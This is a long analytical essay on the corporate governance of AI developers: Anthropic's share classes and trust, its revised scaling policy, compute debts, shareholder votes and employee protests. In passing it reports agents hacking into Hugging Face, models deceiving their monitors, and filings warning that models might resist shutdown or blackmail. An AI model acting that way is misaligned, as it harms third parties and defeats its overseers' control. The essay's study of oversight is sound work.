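Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and they started their own company in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In the days after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME.

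Anthropic, too, is a public benefit corporation. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and had to describe its structure to do so. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

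| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
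| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees vote on their successors. The trust has announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026), and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (on another Anthropic page). The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

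Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would.

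The founders' power comes from the single Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however much Class A stock is issued, so four founders can outvote all public shareholders combined. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. This is unlikely while all seven vote, but once one has left, the other six could split three against three.

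The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each held 241 to 245 million Class A shares, including some options, at the end of September 2026. At the offering price of $83, those holdings are worth about $20 billion each and $141 billion together. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

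Founders easily pass the cost test, while the trustees, by design, barely pass it. Trustees also depend on what the company reports, although they have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Founders who manage the company know what its agents are doing, but because they run the operation, they can hardly serve as a check on it. A home constituency is needed only for a retreat the founders oppose, and in that difficult case the outcome depends on the directors appointed by the trust.

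### How many seats the trust really has

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which drew on the amended prospectus of 2 November. This is consistent with the cover of the October prospectus, which states that the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. The founders' votes decide the other three seats.

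Some accounts seem to contradict this, partly because of vacant seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of 7 October, before the offering. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

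For about five months, the trustees had the right to appoint a majority of the board but left one of those seats empty. With three directors on each side, a vote to stop an operation could have ended in a tie, and under the rules of that time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, such as a long search for a candidate, but nobody outside could make them hurry.

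Even with a full board, the trust has no votes to spare. If three of the trust's four directors want to halt an operation and the fourth sides with the founders, the vote fails by four to three. The trustees could then replace the fourth director, but that would take time and be a public declaration of conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the newsletter writer thezvi also warns that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. Any condition on that seat would matter a great deal, because the trust has no majority without it.

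### Who can overrule the trust

Published accounts also appear to conflict on whether Anthropic's trust can be overruled. In October, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required its consent. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

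The two accounts describe different arrangements. The first was given before the offering, when the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares did not yet exist. Class F was to be created just before the offering closed, and Class E on its completion. According to the cover of the prospectus, the trust only "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which leaves room for an override. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original explanation of the arrangement, already described a failsafe through which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Founders and employees acting together can therefore probably overrule the trust, although neither group can do so alone.

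An employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares she has pledged to charity. This favours people with large holdings, who probably joined early. It may also select for employees who care about more than the share price. But these voters are still colleagues of the founders and work on the operations that a trustee might want to stop.

Altman's supporters in 2023 were his staff and his main investor, and their only leverage was the threat to leave. At Anthropic, the founders and staff would have a vote. Israel's assurance that Anthropic could not repeat OpenAI's crisis looks sound in one sense, because trustees who want to remove a chief executive must work through directors and would find it hard to surprise anyone. But the arrangement lowers the risk of a chaotic dismissal partly by giving the kinds of people who defeated OpenAI's board a formal way to win.

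Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share disappears and the Class E shares expire with it. In thezvi's reading, the trust runs the company from that point, with no bloc of founders and employees able to overrule it. The board also divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Replacing the whole board would take shareholders three annual elections, and replacing a majority of it would take two.

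The plan also covers the loss of the trust's own share. If someone not committed to Anthropic's mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but it is less clear who would enforce them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable stake, and not the people harmed by the company's conduct, can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes.

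### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, called for stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous capabilities. Until 2026, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models whenever the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready.

Such a rule can help a board that wants to stop. A director who proposes a halt then only has to ask whether the safeguards are ready, instead of arguing that this particular danger outweighs this quarter's revenue, usually against managers who know more than she does. The company also damages its reputation if it carries on after publicly promising to stop, much as a leader in Fearon's theory of audience costs does by backing down from a threat.

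Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

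The argument for the change is that a developer who stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead, leaving everyone less safe. This is a serious argument if the rivals really are less careful, but every rival can make it. The condition for pausing, a significant lead, will also seldom hold. WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck since 2023, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

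Risk Reports may help outsiders pass the information test, since they put on record what the company believes about its models. The change made the recall test harder to pass. Directors can still order a pause, but no written rule now specifies when they must.

The old pledge was less firm than it looked. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the trust, so the people who would have had to honour the pledge could rewrite it. Nobody outside Anthropic could impose a sanction if they did.

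In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so the directors have at least reserved the right to stop.

A pause would be expensive for them. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The company could survive a pause of some months, but it would have to keep paying for idle machines, and each payment would strengthen the case for starting again.

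### Should directors be hard to remove?

Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped draft the trust, argue for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and the trust would, over time, let experts in AI and ethics elect most of the board. Anthropic intended it for extreme events, not daily decisions.

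The argument depends on who gains from an operation. Directors who must please owners like those in the hypothetical case of the overcharged residents will keep a harmful operation going. If they stopped it, shareholders could elect others who would restart it. Directors whom the owners cannot remove are free to consider other people's losses. They can also act early, when the harm is only forecast and stopping looks like a waste of money.

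The founders' control rests on the same reasoning. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September warns of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The Straits Times, which carried the report, noted that this should not be controversial in theory, since buyers of the shares know the terms.

But the same protection also shields directors who ought to stop and don't. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes, resisted activist shareholders for years when they pressed for more caution on children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Colonial history also has examples of protected leaders who stopped and others who carried on. De Gaulle could withdraw from Algeria partly because he had more freedom than the weak governments before him, while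 Portugal's dictatorship used its freedom to keep fighting for more than a decade.

Much therefore depends on who the insulated people are and what they know. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its recent recruits are a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist. That criticism may be too demanding, since trustees can take technical advice, and a judge and a central banker have at least practised making unpopular decisions. At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. But the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its nominating committee need not be independent, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on it.

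Outsiders also find it hard to judge the trustees' independence. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops noted that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. He urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the offering might lead to their release.

OpenAI's arrangement is slightly less closed than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has made commitments to two elected attorneys general. Anthropic's trustees answer chiefly to one another, and to the founders and employees if those two groups unite against them. The trustees' opponents would have a remedy if the trustees halted an operation too readily, but people outside the company would have to look for help elsewhere if the trustees failed to halt one that was hurting them.

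## Shareholders and lenders

Taxpayers in a colonial power paid for its wars year after year, and the government had to go back to them for more. A company raises money from shareholders, who own part of it and share in its profits, and from lenders, who are owed a fixed sum with interest. Either group could act somewhat like those taxpayers by refusing money to an operation that was going wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange.

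### How much an owner can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they do not have to pay the company's debts. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offering price can lose at most $8,300, whatever the company's agents do. The rule allows strangers to put savings into a business they cannot supervise, but it also limits how much the owners lose in any disaster.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering an operation with a 95 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a 5 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm (the figures are invented). If the harm occurs, the victims' claims bankrupt the company, so the owners lose their $1 trillion and the victims bear the other $4 trillion. The owners approve the operation because their expected gain is $95 billion and their expected loss is only $50 billion. When the victims' losses are counted too, the expected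 loss is $250 billion, which makes the operation a very bad bet overall.

A fund that owns 2 percent of every listed company should instead vote against. If half of the victims' $4 trillion loss fell on other listed companies, the average cost to their owners would be $100 billion, while the first company's owners expect to make $45 billion. The fund's share of the $55 billion net loss would be $1.1 billion. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, describes the same effect in fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours' houses. The homeowner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.

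Diversified owners are therefore a better constituency than people with all their money in one company, though still a weak one. They ignore harm to people who own no shares. They also own the chipmakers and data centres that profit from the AI race. A fund manager who charges 0.03 percent of assets a year would preserve only $330,000 in annual fees by preventing that $1.1 billion loss, too little to pay for much expertise.

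Insurers might have filled some of this gap, because they have a reason to inspect for the disasters they cover, but they have been pulling out. American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of cover for AI risks by late 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Shareholders then pay the first claims themselves, which strengthens their interest in avoiding ordinary accidents but not in avoiding harm that exceeds the company's value.

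### Computing contracts as a cost of retreat

If the owners did want a retreat, Anthropic would still be bound by its promise to pay for its computers whether it uses them or not. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA on the September draft of the prospectus, gives the terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|
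| Google | at least $111.1bn, to 2033 | No; it owes the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110bn, to 2036 | No; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn, to 2033 | Only after an unremedied material breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2bn | Largely not |
| xAI | up to $84.5bn, to 2029 | Largely yes, at 90 days' notice |

The first four come to $413.7 billion, or roughly 80 percent of the $518 billion total, the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. An agreement with the chipmaker AMD, worth more than $20 billion, makes up the rest.

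Later totals are much larger. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the public filing of 26 October left the total blank, and that MarketWatch put it at up to $807 billion by adding firm commitments and possible spending. An amended filing gave the $895 billion already mentioned, and the total was about $900.9 billion by the time Anthropic priced its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). These totals run to 2045 and include newer deals, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to them.

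A retreat would cost more the further it went. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's sales in October were running at $81 billion a year. If a pause in new models froze sales at that level, the company would be $22 billion a year short before paying salaries. It could cover that for some years, because it had $131.8 billion at the end of September and the share sales added well over $100 billion. If it withdrew its models altogether, it would have no revenue and still owe the full $103 billion a year, so the money would last a little over two years.

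Halting only the agents that work inside Anthropic should be cheaper. Less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also reports that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could sell some of the capacity freed by a halt, at least until rivals released better models and its customers began to leave.

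Some of the financing penalizes slow growth. Anthropic may pay part of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that the interest rate is 9 percent, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company. A board that slowed the business for safety could trigger both the higher rate and the discounted conversion.

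### Why lenders are not more cautious

A lender earns only the agreed interest however well a company does, so it should worry more than a shareholder about things going wrong. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some risk.

Guarantees reduce that worry. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion instead of $25 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders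 while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

Lenders also cannot act unless the borrower breaks the terms of the loan. The terms UA.News describes concern payments and revenue, so a harmful but profitable operation would easily meet them. In the most extreme case, lenders have no more reason for caution than shareholders do because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

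As long as Anthropic has this much cash, it does not depend on new lenders the way the Dutch depended on American aid in 1949. It does need computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could seriously damage the company by withholding it. But they earn money when Anthropic uses more computing power, and much of their investment is in shares without general voting rights.

### What a listing brings into the open

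Before it could list its shares, Anthropic had to publish its accounts, its main contracts and the risks to investors, and it is liable for material misstatements. The risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In the filing for SpaceX, which listed in June, they fill 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Many of the warnings concern the agents. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic tells investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. They might also access other people's systems without the user intending it. Because Anthropic uses its models to build the next ones, a flaw could carry over and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models may arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic adds that an accident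 at another developer could damage its own business, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophe.

Few companies have disclosed such alarming risks to buyers, and nobody who bought the shares can claim they weren't warned. But risk factors describe what could happen, so investors can't learn from them what the agents have actually done. Companies also write them partly as a defence against later lawsuits. thezvi also thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine.

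Since 2023, a listed American company has had to disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of judging it material. That rule does not obviously cover an attack by the company's agents on somebody else's systems, although the company might have to disclose such an attack for other reasons.

Other companies' filings contain some financial information that Anthropic does not control. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found that Amazon had reported $8.0 billion invested in Anthropic notes and that a closed-end fund had valued its exposure at $134 million. Such figures help investors check Anthropic's finances but reveal almost nothing about the agents' conduct, so investors do well on the financial part of the information test and badly on the operational part.

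### Counting the votes

Shareholders at most companies can at least threaten to replace the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's trust and founders choose its directors between them, and the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote also applies to shareholder proposals generally.

The founders also own ordinary shares. According to Financial Express, these give each founder 1.6 percent of the total vote after the offering, or 11.2 percent for all seven.

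| Holder | Share of general votes |
|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 50.1% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 11.2% |
| All other Class A shareholders | 38.7% |

If every outside shareholder voted to halt an operation and every founder voted against, the motion would lose by 61.3% to 38.7%. If the founders voted all their ordinary shares for the motion and only the Class F share against it, it would still lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

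Buying more shares would not help. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders lose their 50.1 percent mainly if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and the company takes it back 450 days after that.

Founders control Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, through special shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half at Alphabet. Their control weakens if they sell enough shares or their company issues enough new ones, whereas new shares do not weaken the position of Anthropic's founders. But Zuckerberg can decide alone, while at Anthropic four people have to agree.

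A bank or insurer that runs agents on someone else's model usually has no such founder. Its shares carry one vote each, and a few large funds may hold enough of them to influence the board. Shareholders are a much more credible constituency there than at the companies that build the models.

### What shareholders have asked for

Even a majority vote would seldom bind the board, because most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. Those on AI have generally asked for information. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The proposal won about 37 percent of votes at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. The same 37 percent among Anthropic's outside shareholders would be about 14 percent of the total vote.

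Getting a proposal onto the ballot has become harder. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff announced that they would not review most companies' reasons for leaving proposals out that season. A shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion may have to sue. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so nobody has tested its shareholders' views on safety.

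### What they did with their money

Investors had their best chance to refuse Anthropic money in November 2026, when it went public after publishing its warnings. The offering was reportedly almost seven times oversubscribed. Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports.

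In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview published by the research firm Morningstar, the interviewer remarked that hardly a week passed without a report of a model going rogue. The analyst answered that he saw this as an operational risk that would reach investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. He seems right about how investors think, and it means that they feel the harm only as far as courts and regulators make the company pay for it.

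Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, so there was no daily price that an incident could move. Valuations from before and after the summer are a rough substitute. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private round, including the new money, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). The November valuation, excluding new money, was more than 40 percent higher. Sales also grew very quickly in those months, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that growth from the effect of any incident. If investors did apply a discount for danger, growth more than offset it.

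The shares did fall soon afterwards, from an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to $82 in premarket trading on the 24th. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes this to a wider sell-off in technology shares and concern about valuations, computing costs and interest rates. On the 23rd, Nvidia rose nearly 30 percent because its chief executive returned. Investors can evidently react within hours, but in these cases they were reacting to financial concerns and a change in management.

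A falling share price also takes no money from the company immediately. When a worried shareholder sells on the Nasdaq, somebody else buys, and Anthropic keeps the money it raised. Such sales hurt the company only when it next wants to sell shares or borrow.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a 2026 listing would be inappropriate because of growing worry about the safety of advanced AI, according to StartupCafe, a Romanian business site citing CNBC. A month earlier, his finance chief had told staff that OpenAI might list in 2027 or sooner. Altman may have been sincere, but markets were also nervous about AI spending, and a delay committed him to very little. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that by mid-November OpenAI was considering a listing the following year, and Altman was warning that the race could encourage excessive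 risk-taking.

### Does capital restrain developers or hurry them?

Investors dislike waste and lawsuits, so they may restrain AI developers. Forrester, a technology consultancy, expects Anthropic's stock market listing to make it more disciplined about whether AI earns its cost. Investors who doubt that it does may refuse to pay for the next data centre. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* describes investors as increasingly worried about debt-funded expansion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If that worry lasts, developers could slow down for reasons unrelated to safety, and the slowdown would probably end as soon as profits recovered, however dangerous the systems were by then.

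The evidence that capital rewards speed is stronger. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could lead to default under its financing agreements. thezvi reads its business plan as having AI improve AI, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted by CBS News, objects that the company is asking investors to fund a race while conceding that AI capabilities may advance faster than safety.

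Founder control, which is supposed to protect Anthropic from this pressure, protects it only from shareholder votes. The founders can outvote shareholders who want the company to go faster as well as those who want it to stop, but the company must still pay its bill from Google and interest at 13 percent. The contracts signed with investors' money do much more to discourage a retreat than the investors could do to order one.

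## Employees

The Algerian war depended on soldiers who obeyed orders, and some of them later told people at home what those orders had been. Employees who build and supervise AI agents are in a similar position. They see the work before directors or investors do, and the company needs at least some of them to keep working. If they object, they can refuse a task, resign, sign a public letter or report the company to the authorities.

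### What staff know and what they own

Researchers at a frontier developer can often read a model's scratchpad, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers used the scratchpads to work out what had happened, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Directors and shareholders did not have that kind of access.

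Staff can be close to the work without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. Staff also know little about other companies. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, was shaken by a published report on the OpenAI agents from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The scratchpads may also become less useful. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes advanced internal models that give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

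Staff do less well on the cost test. French conscripts gained no money from keeping Algeria French, but AI researchers usually own shares in their employer and receive more over several years if they stay. An engineer still owed 20,000 Anthropic shares, worth $1.66 million at the offering price, would lose $166,000 if halting an operation lowered the share price by a tenth. If she resigned in protest, she would lose all $1.66 million, and the operation would probably continue without her.

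Fear of losing shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and it could cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists exposed it. Few people will give up that much money to speak, so usually only some of the employees who have doubts will voice them publicly.

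The staff of a bank or insurer that runs agents on someone else's model own fewer shares, if any. A claims handler who sees agents rejecting valid claims might even gain from a halt, because the agents may be about to replace her. Her managers can then attribute her complaint to self-interest, sometimes correctly. Civil servants have no shares to lose, but they may be committing a crime if they describe classified work to a newspaper.

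### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

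Google's withdrawal from Maven is probably the clearest case of AI workers getting their company to back down, but Google put the contract's value at only $9 million, a tiny amount for a company of its size. The employees also could not end the operation itself, which the Defense Department continued with other contractors. In 2024 the department gave Palantir, a data company, a $480 million contract for Maven software.

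A smaller refusal that year may have been more telling. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud business had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates a customer's data from other networks. Google needed the feature to win classified work, but managers postponed it. The engineers had that much influence because few others could do the job.

Google was much less accommodating later. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, and it kept the contract. In February 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons from its principles. Nimbus was worth far more than Maven, and engineers were probably easier to replace after two years of layoffs across the industry.

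Employees have also tried to organise across companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a protest over military AI after Anthropic rejected terms sought by the US government. The signatories accused officials of playing the companies off against one another, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Olson's theory would predict some benefit from such a letter, since workers are more likely to take a risk if they know how many others will join them. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work, and people who sign may not go that far.

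### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by AI workers, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

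The letter warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

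Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of the share of each lab's staff who had signed the letter by the first evening. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
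| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Many senior people signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it, which was easy because it didn't require them to do anything. An employee who signs the same letter as her chief executive is not defying him. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they worried more about future employers or public abuse than about their managers.

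The letter's signatories also held a wide range of views, as The Decoder notes. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who signed was "not in favor of stopping". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. People who agree that there should be a way to slow or stop AI development may disagree about when to use it, and a company could continue a particular operation without losing most of them.

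The companies slowed down in places. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow development, perhaps together with other developers (Ghaffary and Metz, *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*).

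Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, from November to January and had paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that he might extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. These steps count as a retreat because Anthropic could have gone ahead. Staff pressure may have contributed, but so may public alarm and the views of Amodei, who had signed the letter himself. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

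### Resigning in public

Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. Ghaffary and Metz report that the post drew more than 150 million views within days.

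Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier resignations had not drawn this kind of public support from senior colleagues. A company finds it harder to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when current employees agree with him.

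Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published their concerns that week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. In November, Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explained why he had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He thought its leaders were sincere. But people who believe their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and he was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind.

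Zarkesh's argument makes staff concern less reassuring, because an employee can take the danger very seriously and still oppose a halt if she expects a worse company to take the lead. French officers who believed that withdrawal would hand Algeria to the enemy reasoned similarly.

Resignation can also move a critic from one competitor to another. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and he joined Anthropic, according to Infobae. Anthropic gained a researcher, while OpenAI lost an internal critic, the weakness of exit that Hirschman noticed on the Nigerian railways. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both companies in a single week in February 2026. Both companies kept training models.

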